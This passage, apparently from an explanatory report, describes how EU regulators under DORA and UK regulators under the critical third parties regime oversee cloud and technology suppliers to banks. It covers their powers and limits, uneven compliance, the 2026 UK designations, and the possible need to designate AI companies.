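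PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* describes annual risk analyses, reporting duties and on-site inspections, with about 30 supervisors starting work in 2026. Regulators can fine a supplier that refuses to give them information or let them inspect it. They can only recommend changes to how the supplier runs its systems, though national authorities can order banks to stop using the supplier as a last resort. That order is hard to use when the supplier is difficult to replace, because the banks would lose a service they rely on. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) also reports doubts about how much control European regulators will have over American cloud companies.

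The law has produced useful information, including the first annual review's finding that third parties cause a third of ICT failures (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). Compliance is uneven, however. Legal 500's *MFSA Dear CEO Letter* (2026) reports that Malta's regulator found firms getting better at assessing their reliance on particular suppliers, but some did not test all their important systems every year and others had no formal contract with a supplier. Vixio's *ESAs’ List Of Critical ICT Providers Marks A Key Milestone* warns that critical suppliers may use official oversight as a reason to offer customers less contractual protection, although the customers remain responsible for their own risks.

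Britain has a similar regime under a 2023 Act. The Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee them jointly. According to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*, these regulators can gather information, assess a supplier's resilience, and make and enforce rules, but only for the services it provides to the financial sector. Suppliers must communicate promptly with regulators and customers during a major incident, according to the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026).

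The British Treasury's first four designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reported five more on 17 November, bringing the total to nine. By then the British regulators had been using their powers for only four months, which was too short to show whether suppliers had become more reliable.

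Neither regime limits a supplier's market share, as the cap proposed in 2003 would have, and neither covers hospitals or employers. Both were designed mainly for computing services, so they may cover a bank's AI model only because the bank buys it through a designated cloud provider. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee welcomed the first four designations but said the government might need to add specific AI companies as financial firms use more AI.
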